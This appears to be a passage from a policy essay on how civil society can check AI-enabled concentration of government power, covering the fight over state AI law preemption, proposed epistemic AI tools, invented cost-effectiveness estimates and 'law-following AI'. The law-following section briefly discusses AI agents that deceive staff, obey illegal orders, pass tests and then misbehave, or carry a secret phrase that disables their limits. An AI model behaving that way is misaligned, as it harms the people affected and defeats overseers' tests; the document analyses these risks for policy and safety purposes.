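This explanation fits the results, but with so few experiments, a different one could fit them too. Michigan's legislators, for instance, changed their votes after a few calls that contained no threat.

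### The fight over state AI laws

Researchers cannot randomise a national campaign, so they have to judge its effect from the record of what happened. The best recent example began in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This is a form of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state or local law. Lawyers might have used the bill to challenge local limits on facial recognition.

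Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against the ban, as did 17 Republican governors, more than 260 state legislators and over 140 campaign groups. Because no Democrat supported the budget bill, Republican leaders could lose only three of their 53 senators. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed with Ted Cruz, the ban's main backer, to shorten it to five years and exempt some child-safety laws. She abandoned the deal a day later after critics said the exemptions were too weak. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) describes her as instrumental in defeating the plan. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) records.

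The campaign was less dominant than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he knew he had lost, and a few days earlier most Republican senators had seemed ready to accept some version of it. The letters took little effort to write, but many of the signers were governors and prosecutors who had power of their own to defend. The coalition also had the advantage Baumgartner and his colleagues identified, because it only had to keep the law as it was. Still, without the campaign's publicity, some of those senators probably wouldn't have heard much about one clause in a huge budget bill.

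The ban's supporters then tried other routes:

| Date | Attempt to override state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A clause in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to sue states and threatened some of their broadband money | In force |
| March 2026 | A White House plan that asked Congress for a national standard | No law yet |
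| June 2026 | A draft bill to freeze state laws on AI development for three years | Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would block some new state rules for developers of the largest models | One sponsor is rewriting it |

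None of these attempts has had the effect the ten-year ban would have had. A president can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued soon after the executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) shows that the group then contested each new attempt, mainly with articles and formal comments. This work was low-cost, but it had to continue for a year after the victory.

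Legally weak threats may still affect what states do. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a milder version. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original law from the start, so the lawsuits may only have hastened the change.

In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill to make large AI developers publish safety plans. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One letter seems to have been enough to stop the bill, given who sent it. But Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

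The June draft again drew similar opponents. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes objections from unions and consumer groups, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Fiefia calling three years "a lifetime in AI" at a panel on 1 December.

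In return, the draft would have required independent audits of the largest AI developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought this did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But a strict national law could protect people better than a mix of state laws, some of them weak. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, told the December panel that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small firms.

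Time has probably helped the states. Schruers' group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said in May 2026 that state laws become harder to override the longer Congress waits (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Delaying a federal ban on such laws can therefore be more valuable than it seems at the time.

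The November 2026 elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are weaker than the Act. She may have to proceed without her Republican co-sponsor. The change of majority may do more to protect state laws than any of the letters since July 2025.

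The coalition's win put no direct limit on the federal government, which is the government most able to misuse AI. Most of the state laws in question apply to companies. Some also apply to public bodies, such as a Texas law that requires government agencies to disclose when people are dealing with AI. But a state generally can't regulate a federal agency, so even a complete victory for the states would leave the Pentagon and the immigration service free to use AI as before. The win did keep fifty state legislatures able to make rules, which matters if the federal government makes bad ones.

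### Would these results carry over to a national government?

The Indonesian result is the hardest to apply to a national government. Village heads feared the auditors because the auditors answered to a higher level of government, which the villages couldn't control. A national government has no level above it. Its auditors work inside it or answer to its legislature, and a ruler can try to remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse in federal agencies. Audits of AI might still work well against a city police department or a single ministry, as long as the officials who oversee it want to know the truth.

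Photographing the count works because the tally is on paper and on a wall, where anyone can copy it. Volunteers can also map licence plate cameras because they are in public view, but they can't photograph a search inside an agency's database. The nearest equivalent would be a log that automatically copies each search to a court or a legislative committee before the agency can edit it. Civil society can campaign for such a log but can't create one, and in the case over federal personnel records, it took a lawsuit to see the existing logs.

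Letters are more likely to work in state legislatures and city councils, on low-profile questions such as how long the police may keep license plate records, because few voters write about these and the parties often have no fixed position. They are less likely to work on immigration enforcement, where many voters write, the parties have fixed positions, and the federal government has used surveillance most aggressively. Letters to legislators are useless if the legislature no longer has a say because the president has acted by executive order or an agency has bought the software on its own.

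The trials of voter information suggest that a careful report on government surveillance may change few votes if it is published shortly before an election. Voters may respond more to an issue that has been in the news for months. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and her colleagues, more than half of voters in November 2026 said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question combined the two, so some of those voters may have cared more about a nearby data centre than about the government's use of AI.

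## Could AI tools make civil society a stronger check?

Reading contracts, mapping cameras and checking vote counts take volunteers' time, and AI could do much of this work for them. Rose Hadshar's *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026) argues that epistemic tools, which help people find out what is true, follow what a government is doing and coordinate, could be an important defence. Hadshar, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, works at Forethought, a research organisation that has published designs for such tools. She wrote the note in half an hour and made only the optimistic case, expecting others to supply the objections.

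### Why the tools might be easy to introduce

Many plans for preventing concentrated power need a government to pass a law or an AI company to change its policy, and either may refuse. A programmer can build an epistemic tool without approval from either. Persuading people to use it is harder, but Hadshar points out that some tools need only a few users. If journalists can investigate public records much faster, their readers benefit without using the software themselves. Lawyers, economists and academics could use such tools to check claims more reliably before giving advice.

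Hadshar also argues, more ambitiously, that if everyone correctly understood their own interests, a leader who wanted too much power would struggle to win a majority among voters or legislators. Courts and legislatures respond to public opinion, so they would be more willing to resist. She accepts that a president might be strong enough to ignore public opinion, or might collude with powerful companies, but asks why people who understood the danger wouldn't have organised against that president earlier.

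For historical support, she cites research by Boese and colleagues, who found that backsliding governments usually attack free expression and civil society first. She also notes that other scholars give a different order. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, for example, think leaders start by capturing the courts and law enforcement, as Poland's government did with the Constitutional Tribunal. The order matters because evidence of wrongdoing is much less useful once no independent court will hear it.

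### How would they work?

Journalists and researchers already investigate governments using public material such as company records, satellite images and official statements. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on "strategic awareness" describes how AI could automate this. Suppose a city council's agenda lists a contract for camera software:

1. The tool keeps a database of facts about people and organisations, along with its earlier inferences about them.
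2. It compares the agenda item with the database, and finds that two of the supplier's other customers discovered federal agencies searching their data.
3. It suggests several explanations for the purchase, with the evidence for each.
4. It sends a reporter a page of the most important points, and she can ask it questions.

Forethought admits that such a tool would have the least information where people need it most, because officials hide their most important decisions. Officials who knew about the tool would also choose more carefully what to publish. And an AI model can easily produce a plausible theory about someone's motives that nobody can check.

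A second tool would trace where a claim came from. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on "collective epistemics" describes a tool that would break a document into claims, follow each claim's citations back to the original data, and guess at links the writer left out. It would then score each source, marking down those with conflicts of interest and those that cite one another in a circle. If a police chief said that cameras solve a fifth of all crimes, the tool might show a reporter that three reports with this figure all relied on one study by the camera company. Mistakes would accumulate over long chains of citations. If the tool gets each link right 95% of the time, it would get a whole chain of five links right 77% of the time and a chain of ten 60% of the time.

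The same designs include a tool that tracks how reliable people and organisations have been. It would collect someone's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and check the factual claims against primary sources and the predictions and promises against what happened. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars. The tool could have helped Flock's critics, since broken promises persuaded many councils to leave. But the people it rated badly might sue, delete their old statements or build a rival tracker that rated them well.

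Other tools would help people act together. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an AI system that would interview 3 to 300 people privately, map where they agree, and revise a proposal until most of them can accept it. Another system would learn what its users want and introduce those who share a goal. Workers considering a strike could use it, but Forethought acknowledges that people plotting a coup could too.

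Another proposed tool would let citizens check how an institution behaves, such as what its police search for, without seeing the sensitive information it holds. Unlike the other tools, it would need the government's permission.

### What have groups built?

The best-documented projects are in Brazil. *Leveraging AI for Democracy* (Kerley, Miller and Campagnucci, 2024), a National Endowment for Democracy collection, includes Fernanda Campagnucci's account of two run by her organisation, Open Knowledge Brasil. One of them, Serenata de Amor, launched in 2016. It compares the expenses of members of Congress with past spending and flags unusual ones, such as a very expensive meal. Its founders had to extract the figures from pictures of receipts until Congress, under public pressure, began publishing better data. People across Brazil wanted to copy the project in their own cities, but few cities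 published data the software could use.

Querido Diário, a project that began in 2021, tackles that problem. Brazilian cities announce laws, purchases and staff changes in official gazettes, mostly as long PDF files in no fixed format. Dozens of volunteers write programs that extract the text and put it in one searchable place. By 2024 the project covered more than 410 cities, which have 30% of Brazil's population but make up only about 7% of its municipalities. Campagnucci hopes that language models will let a resident ask which company won the contract to clean a river and whether the price later rose.

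Those figures measure coverage, and Campagnucci gives none for money recovered or officials punished. She is more specific about the difficulties. Experts have to label documents by hand before a model can learn from them, and donors are reluctant to pay for such unglamorous work. Cloud companies charge in dollars, and agencies keep changing their file formats.

Protest movements have also experimented with AI. Belarus's opposition put forward a chatbot as a "candidate" in the tightly controlled election of February 2024, partly because the police couldn't arrest it. In Kenya that summer, opponents of the tax bill built one AI tool to explain the bill and another to describe politicians' wrongdoing. President Ruto withdrew the bill, but huge crowds were protesting by then, and nobody seems to have measured how much the tools contributed.

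In *AI and Democracy*, a Carnegie Endowment study, George and Klaus (2026) call the field "diverse, fragmented, and boutique". They think projects led by governments or technology companies tend to have larger and more immediate effects than civil society projects because those governments and companies have more resources. Small studies of AI-assisted public discussion have found less hostile messages and more agreement, but George and Klaus say that few people have documented real effects outside experiments.

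Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab held workshops for activists, academics and technologists in December 2024 and December 2025. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026), the report on the second workshop, calls for a rigorous test of whether AI tools help movements reach their goals, and says researchers planned one for the autumn and winter of 2026. Until they publish the results, the case for epistemic tools rests mostly on designs and anecdotes.

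### Would the tools survive a hostile government?

Hadshar thinks epistemic tools are worth having even if other plans are individually more promising, because laws and company policies could all fail together in a bad political climate. A simple example shows why this might matter. Suppose the climate is equally likely to be favourable or hostile. In a hostile climate every policy fails, and in a favourable one each policy has a 60% chance of working. Campaigners are already pursuing two policies and can add one more project:

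| What they add | Chance that at least one project works |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% |
| A third policy, with a 30% chance overall | 47% |
| Tools with a 20% chance in either climate | 54% |
| Tools with a 40% chance in a favourable climate and none in a hostile one | 45% |

Tools that don't depend on the climate add more than twice as much as the third policy, even though they are less likely to work. But they lose this advantage if a hostile government can disable them.

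AI tools can sometimes make civil society a stronger check. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) includes an account from a participant in Harvard's first workshop of how Russian activists used AI to analyse camera footage from polling stations in the 2018 election. The software counted people as they entered, voted and left, and checked for unusual movements near the ballot boxes. The activists found likely cases of ballot stuffing, and the government then stopped releasing the footage.

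Brazil's projects also depend on what officials publish. A group that builds its tool on a company's model must follow that company's rules. George and Klaus note that OpenAI has emphasised its ban on political uses of its AI, and it isn't obvious how such a ban would apply to a protest movement.

Some evidence is harder to cut off. Kerley and colleagues mention journalists who found illegal mines in satellite images and searched leaked files such as the Panama Papers. Volunteers mapped Flock's cameras without anyone's permission. Tools that work on such evidence fit Hadshar's argument much better than tools that need an official database.

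### Does the state gain more than its critics?

A government can use the same software, and it has more money and data that nobody else has. Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main early users of its tools for strategic awareness, and worries that whoever can afford the most computing power will outmanoeuvre everyone else. Participants in the Harvard workshops thought authoritarian governments were already ahead of the movements opposing them.

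Cheap analysis may still help the poorer side more, because a government can already afford analysts. In Milwaukee, the ACLU faced 196,688 emails that mentioned facial recognition. A lawyer who read one a minute would need almost 3,300 hours. If each email contained 500 tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for, a model would have to process about 98 million tokens. At the prices Forethought gave in December 2025, that would cost at least $33 and perhaps a few thousand dollars, which a small group might be able to raise. But the police would have to release the emails first, and a model wouldn't help the group obtain them.

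AI can also make cheap actions less effective. Chenoweth and colleagues ask whether activists should send legislators AI-written messages made to look as if they came from constituents. Phone calls probably worked in Michigan because legislators seldom heard from voters, and legislators may stop listening if they can't tell which messages are real. Records requests could have a similar problem. If AI agents file thousands of them, an agency that is already slow could fall further behind or use the volume as an excuse for tighter rules.

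### Unequal access to the best models

Developers may offer their most capable models only to governments and selected customers. Civil society would then have to rely on older models or open ones, which anyone can download and run. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

For much of this work, a four-month lag hardly matters. Reno's contract for licence plate readers lasts eight years, so residents can still learn something by using a model to analyse it a few months late. Some tasks don't need an advanced model. Kerley and colleagues describe a group that used graph algorithms, which map connections such as those between companies and officials, to find corruption in government purchasing. The lag matters more in contests such as hacking, where a government could break into activists' phones before the activists had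 the tools to protect them. Four months would also mean a larger difference in ability if AI began to improve much faster.

Cost and language barriers may exclude more groups than the lag does. Running a free model still requires expensive hardware or a cloud account, and Chenoweth and colleagues warn that some movements can't afford the AI agents that richer organisations use. Models also work less well in many languages than in English. Campagnucci found that even Portuguese, with over 200 million speakers, lacked the labelled text that developers have for English.

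In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar also supported giving several branches of government the best AI systems. A legislature could then examine a president's plans with software as good as the president's. That would help civil society indirectly, but someone in government would have to approve and fund it.

### Who acts on what the tools find?

AI tools can find hidden contracts but can't cancel them. Hadshar's argument depends on courts and legislatures responding to an informed public, but experiments on informing voters and legislators have had mixed results.

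Forethought replies that most of the benefit would come from deterrence, because officials who expect people to catch their lies will tell fewer of them. Deterrence worked on officials in Indonesia and Afghanistan who feared the consequences, but a politician whose supporters don't mind the lies has little reason to stop.

People may also understand a surveillance system and still want it. Dunwoody's mayor supported licence plate readers because of shoplifting, and better information about federal searches might not have changed her mind. Hadshar allows for such cases, saying that an informed majority would resist concentrated power unless it served their interests.

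The tools look most useful to people who already have the power to act and lack only evidence, such as a lawyer with a case in court or a councillor preparing to vote on a contract. This supports Hadshar's point that a few users can be enough.

### What activists risk by using AI

An organiser who asks a chatbot to plan a march leaves the plan on a company's servers, where hackers might steal it or a court might order the company to hand it over. Chenoweth reports that workshop participants saw this as a serious surveillance risk. A tool that introduces people with shared goals would be even more dangerous, because police could use its database to find out who wanted to organise. Forethought hasn't found a good solution. Governments can use the data for surveillance if it is easy to see, but hiding it from everyone lets criminals use the system to collude.

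Mistakes can also be dangerous. Chenoweth and colleagues warn that models invent facts, flatter their users and may know little about local conditions, and that bad advice could get an activist killed. Some participants in the first workshop thought AI could identify infiltrators. Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, five of them infiltrators, and uses a tool that catches 90% of infiltrators but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The tool would flag about 54 people, about 50 of them innocent. Acting on those results could harm the movement more than the infiltrators would.

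Relying on AI may also weaken the organisation itself. New volunteers often learn to organise by doing routine tasks, so automating those tasks could leave a movement with fewer experienced leaders. Outreach went better for some practitioners, who found that many people were happy to talk to a chatbot even when they knew it was one. But Chenoweth has blamed some recent failures of protest movements on organisers choosing what was easiest to arrange, and AI makes many more things easy to arrange.

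Chenoweth and colleagues advise movements to control their own AI systems as far as possible and to assume that someone is watching. A small open model on a laptop keeps a movement's plans off a company's servers and works during an internet shutdown. But it is less capable, and police who seize an unlocked laptop can read everything on it.

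## Is the easiest action also the one that matters most?

A small group with $100,000 could campaign against one city's cameras, build a tool for reading government contracts, or help fund a much bigger effort that will probably fail. The city campaign is the easiest to win. Whether it does the most good depends on how much a win would reduce the risk of concentrated government power, and how much of that reduction would last.

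### An estimate with invented numbers

These considerations fit into one formula:

expected impact per dollar = (chance of the immediate win × reduction in risk if the win held fully × share left after substitution × share that persists) ÷ cost

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a $100,000 campaign has a 60% chance of success, and success would cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points. A $10 million effort has only a 5% chance of success, but success would cut the risk by one percentage point.

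| | Small campaign | Large effort |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Chance of the immediate win | 60% | 5% |
| Reduction in risk if the win held fully | 0.001 points | 1 point |
| Expected impact per dollar if both wins hold fully | 6 × 10^-11 | 5 × 10^-11 |
| The same, if substitution undoes 90% of the small win | 6 × 10^-12 | 5 × 10^-11 |

The small campaign is initially worth slightly more than the large effort, but substitution cuts its value to about an eighth of the large effort's. It would have to keep at least five sixths of its effect to stay ahead. This comparison is a little unfair to the small campaign, because big wins erode too. If the large effort also lost half its effect, the small campaign would need to keep only about 42%.

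The chance of winning matters less here than how much a win would reduce the risk. Raising the small campaign's chance from 60% to 100% would make it only 1.7 times as valuable, while the reduction in risk from a win differs a thousandfold between the two options. Campaigners can estimate their chance of winning fairly well from past campaigns, but they can only guess at the reduction in risk.

Guesses like these can't separate options whose scores are within a factor of ten. If each of the four inputs to a score could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, some would cancel out. Each score could still be wrong by a factor of nine, and the ratio between two scores by a factor of about 22. The estimate is more useful for finding which input would change the answer.

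A donor with $10 million could also pay for 100 small campaigns. About 60 would succeed, and if their effects added up without any substitution, the risk would fall by 0.06 points. The large effort's expected reduction is similar, at 0.05 points. But even if all 100 campaigns succeeded, the risk would fall by only 0.1 points, so a donor who wants a large reduction has to fund the large effort and accept that it will probably achieve nothing.

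### Why an easy win may be a small one

Governments are most willing to give up the things they value least. Itasca County dropped cameras it hardly needed, while Los Angeles police found another supplier. 80,000 Hours points out that most people who could gain from extreme concentration of power are already powerful. They can oppose limits in advance, hide what they are doing, or remove a limit once it becomes inconvenient. If so, a list of past victories will overrepresent cases where the government didn't mind giving in.

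Easy wins are also mostly local. A city council can stop its own police from using a tool such as facial recognition. But the army, the tax agency and the immigration service answer to the national government, so a president could still use the tool through them even if every city in the country banned it.

But officials resist what threatens them now, which isn't always what would matter most later. A president may fight hard to keep this year's immigration raids going and care little about how an AI system bought in 2035 will respond to an illegal order. Legislators also don't know which party will hold the presidency by then, so both parties have some reason to limit the president's power. Rules for future systems could therefore be important and still meet less resistance than limits on cameras already on the street.

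### Why cheap early work may matter a lot

Rose Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that it is probably easier to influence events while the world still resembles today's, because people understand the institutions involved and can predict roughly how they will respond. Only people can work on the early problems, while large amounts of AI labour may help with later ones. She also warns that by the time anyone tries to seize power, the institution they use might be some new mixture of people and AI, and careful plans for protecting today's US government could be irrelevant. This warning applies to early rules too.

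An early rule also has the advantage that Baumgartner and his colleagues found for existing policy, whether the rule is good or bad. If a government adopts permissive rules first, campaigners have the harder job of changing them.

The main value of small wins might be that they build organisations. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, gives examples from labour campaigns. The Warehouse Worker Resource Center won a California law limiting productivity quotas that employers enforce with software, and workers' groups are now pushing similar bills in other states. Nurses at the health-care company Kaiser Permanente stopped the introduction of software that underestimated how sick patients were, and made the company set up a committee to oversee it.

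This indirect effect could easily outweigh the direct one. Suppose the invented city campaign also trains people who raise the chance of a national victory by a tenth of a percentage point, and that victory would cut the risk by one percentage point. The training then adds 1 × 10^-10 per dollar, about 17 times what the campaign achieves directly after substitution and twice the value of the large effort.

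A tenth of a point is far too small to measure, so this argument is hard to confirm or refute. In AI Now's examples, some groups won one campaign after another, but they may have been strong to begin with. Winning can also lead a group to disband. If it disbands after its city cancels a contract, it won't be there to object when the police propose a new one.

Groups also need to want the same thing for their efforts to add up. In *AI and countervailing power in the UK*, Ibison describes a November 2024 workshop, held by the British charity the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, that was mainly about the power of companies. Participants said that campaign groups were short of money, competed for it, and had no simple demand in common. They contrasted this with the run-up to Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, when bereaved families, children's charities and groups for fraud victims all supported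 a legal "duty of care" for online platforms. A demand to stop AI-enabled concentration of power is much vaguer than a demand for a duty of care.

### A win has to come in time and outlast the technology

A campaign can force a promise from a government only while the government still needs something from the campaign's supporters, such as their votes, work or willingness to serve. Surveillance may stop people organising before that need ends, so campaigns could have less time to win than forecasts of full automation suggest.

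The promise also has to cover systems that don't exist yet. A ban on one company's cameras stops helping once police want drones instead. Limits on data, like New Hampshire's, should stay useful longer. For AI agents that work as officials, the closest equivalent would be a rule about which orders they may carry out.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents with government powers should refuse to break the law, however loyal they otherwise are to the officials they serve. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", which would avoid breaking the law only when doing so might get its boss into trouble.

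A human official who breaks the law may face prison or a lawsuit, but neither threat applies to an AI henchman. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine. The missed doses permanently damage the prisoner's eyesight. He can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant law applies only to a "person", the system deceived the medical staff, and some states are immune from such claims.

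Because of gaps like this, O'Keefe and colleagues want the government to test agents before using them in sensitive jobs, and to reject any that score too low. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress could make this a condition of funding the agents. They worry, among other things, that a tax agency's AI might single out the president's opponents for audits and leave no record of the decision. A law-following agent would have to refuse, as Nixon's tax chief, Johnnie Walters, did.

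The idea is hard to get around by switching suppliers or models, because a condition on funding applies to every supplier and every later model. It also requires less change than it may seem to. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an evaluation of the proposal, explains that the ordinary law of agency already assumes that someone who acts for another person keeps a separate duty to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues say that leading AI companies have begun telling their systems to follow the law.

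It is harder to be confident that the tests would work. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) distinguishes an AI agent that merely behaves lawfully from one that treats the law as binding, and warns that agents often find ways to score well on a measure without doing what it was meant to check. An agent might refuse every illegal order during testing and obey one later. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also warn that someone could build in a secret phrase that switches off the agent's limits.

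Existing laws may also fit AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on intent, and that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a police officer may lawfully watch people on a street, but a system that watches every street all day can reveal where everyone lives, worships and protests.

The biggest limitation of law-following AI is that governments can concentrate power legally. US immigration agents can buy location data without a warrant, and Poland's ruling party took over the court that decided what the constitution meant. A law-following agent would have gone along with both, unless it trusted its own reading of the law over the government's. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list this as an open question, since a president might argue that Congress can't take away his authority to interpret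 the law for the executive branch. Law-following AI would therefore help more against a coup or a plainly illegal order than against an elected government that changes the law first.

Campaigners could make the simpler demand that governments not use AI agents at all, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this is wise. The public would lose faster services, rival countries might use AI agents anyway, and officials may need AI to supervise the AI that companies build.

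Work on law-following AI has so far been inexpensive. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records a three-day meeting of just over forty scholars. A few lawyers and programmers could draft a model law or a test for AI agents, but only a government could make either compulsory.

### Writing limits into contracts

Agencies can set conditions in their AI contracts without waiting for Congress. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the US government, published a draft of such conditions on 6 March 2026. The draft would have removed limits on the government's use of AI. According to *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, suppliers would have had to give the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful"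 use. Another law firm, Baker Botts, interpreted the draft in *GSA's New AI Clause* as preventing suppliers from keeping their own safety restrictions.

GSA then revised the draft and gave contractors until 3 August to comment. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* that the contractors thought it had improved but still wanted changes. By 1 October, GSA had accepted some of the public's comments and issued terms that agencies could use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

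A public comment on purchasing terms may take only a few days to write, about as little work as a records request, and it could affect every later purchase under those terms. But suppliers have professional lawyers to write their comments, and they mainly want to protect their business. Campaign groups would have to ask for things that suppliers have less reason to request, such as a log of all searches, which a court or legislature could inspect.

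The Pentagon's contract guidance from autumn 2026 shows how much a purchasing rule can cover. It carries out a presidential order against what the administration considers ideological bias in AI. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that suppliers may have to document how they trained a model and what safeguards it has. If the department complains about a model's answer, suppliers have 15 business days to respond. Following the principles against bias is a material term of the contract, so the department has grounds to act against a supplier that won't fix a violation. An agency could use the same method to require that AI systems refuse illegal orders, or to make suppliers adjust their systems to suit the president's opinions.

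A supplier can also insist on limits itself, as Anthropic did over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that in the company's later lawsuits, one court permanently blocked a key measure against it, but an appeals court upheld another, which lets the Pentagon remove its products. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude, at a 40% discount under a GSA agreement of 27 October described in Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Anthropic has therefore kept many government customers but lost the Pentagon, whose plans it most wanted to limit.

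Some purchasing rules last longer than others. An agency that can issue terms without formal rulemaking can probably replace them just as quickly. Repealing a condition in a funding law takes a vote in Congress. Existing contracts may keep their terms for years after the policy changes.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group spends its $100,000 campaigning for a purchasing rule and has a 2% chance of winning. The rule would cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points, but substitution removes half of that effect and time removes half of the rest. The expected reduction in risk is 2.5 × 10^-11 per dollar, about four times that of the city campaign after substitution, even though the group is 30 times less likely to win. Cheap actions are therefore not always easy, and some of the best ones may usually fail.

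### Where people disagree about priorities

80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the danger in mind rather than work on it directly, and thinks it is too early to tell what works. If so, the lessons from an early project may matter more than its direct results. As of September 2025, the organisation knew of only one public grant programme on AI-enabled concentration of power, worth $4 million.

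However, a good rule may become harder to pass while campaigners wait for research. Suppose it has a 20% chance of passing today but only 10% in five years, because people will have less leverage by then. Five years of research would have to double the value of the rule that campaigners ask for to make up for the delay. Groups that already fight surveillance also can't pause their work while researchers decide whether theirs is the best approach.

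Hadshar agrees that existing work against corruption, monopolies and abuse of power is helpful. But she doesn't expect defending today's checks to be enough when officials can have large AI workforces that are loyal to them personally. Competition law and ordinary investigative journalism won't produce law-following AI or audits that look for hidden loyalties in a model, so she wants people to work on both directly. She says she is more confident in these aims than in any particular measure.

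Her proposals still rely on the older institutions. If an agency ignores a rule that its AI must follow the law, someone has to find out, sue, and win before a judge whose rulings the government obeys. The lawyers and reporters who keep that possible help her proposals work, even if they have never considered AI coups.

Pessimists believe the underlying forces are too strong for any civil society action to make a lasting difference. In their view, once governments no longer need people's labour, or a single developer has an enormous lead, powerful people could ignore whatever a campaign had won.

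This may be right, but it affects the choice between campaigns less than it seems to. If there is a 70% chance that the pessimists are right and every win becomes worthless, the expected value of each action falls by 70% and their order stays the same. Pessimism is a reason to work on a different problem, or to favour actions that might succeed even if the pessimists are right. A law that gives citizens a share of the income from AI might be one, if it passed while their votes still counted. Nobody yet knows how strong these forces will be. Hadshar notes, half joking, that some critics call the problem too easy to need work and others call it too hard, so it may be somewhere in the middle.

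The AI Now Institute would put much more effort into organising large numbers of people around their wages, bills and public services. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 and won some contractual protection against AI. A union of Pennsylvania state employees negotiated a workers' board to oversee the state's use of generative AI. Local activism led to pauses in data centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile. The best argument for this approach is that a large, organised membership can act again in elections, strikes and court cases, and can defend wins that a few experts could not.

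Most of these campaigns targeted companies, though, and a company that can't build a data centre in one place may build it elsewhere. AI Now also concedes that hardly anyone in the technology industry belongs to a union and that nobody has seriously tried to organise its workers at scale. If unions are going to try, they should do so soon, while employers still need the workers who might walk out.

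AI Now and O'Keefe's group disagree about what to demand. AI Now prefers clear bans to audits and risk assessments, which need capable regulators to enforce them and which it says have often strengthened the leading companies. O'Keefe and his colleagues rely on testing. AI Now is probably right about cameras and face searches, since anyone can understand a ban and a banned tool is harder to replace when the rule covers the whole technology. A complete ban on AI agents that draft decisions and handle cases looks unlikely to last, and testing these agents is better than using them untested.

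### How a campaign could make things worse

The formula also has to account for possible harm. In the invented example, a 10% chance of raising the risk by 0.006 points would cancel out the small campaign's 60% chance of cutting it by 0.001 points.

Campaigns risk turning the issue into a party fight. Hadshar first wrote her 80,000 Hours article about AI-enabled coups, then changed the subject to "extreme power concentration", partly because people were less likely to fight about it. "Boring is good," she says. AI Now writes of "tech oligarchs" and treats the Trump administration's closeness to them as a weakness to exploit. That may bring in people angry about their bills, but it could drive away Republicans, and 17 Republican governors helped defeat the ban on state AI laws. But a boring campaign wouldn't have filled a hearing room in Milwaukee. Quiet work suits a campaign to change a purchasing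 rule that few voters have heard of, but campaigners may need to bring a crowd to persuade a city council.

Publicity could also prompt people to seize power. 80,000 Hours worries that if everyone believes their rivals are about to use AI to take control, some will try to do it first, and that a detailed account of how a small group could succeed would inspire people to attempt it. This is a good reason not to publish plans for a coup, but it hardly applies to asking the police which software they use.

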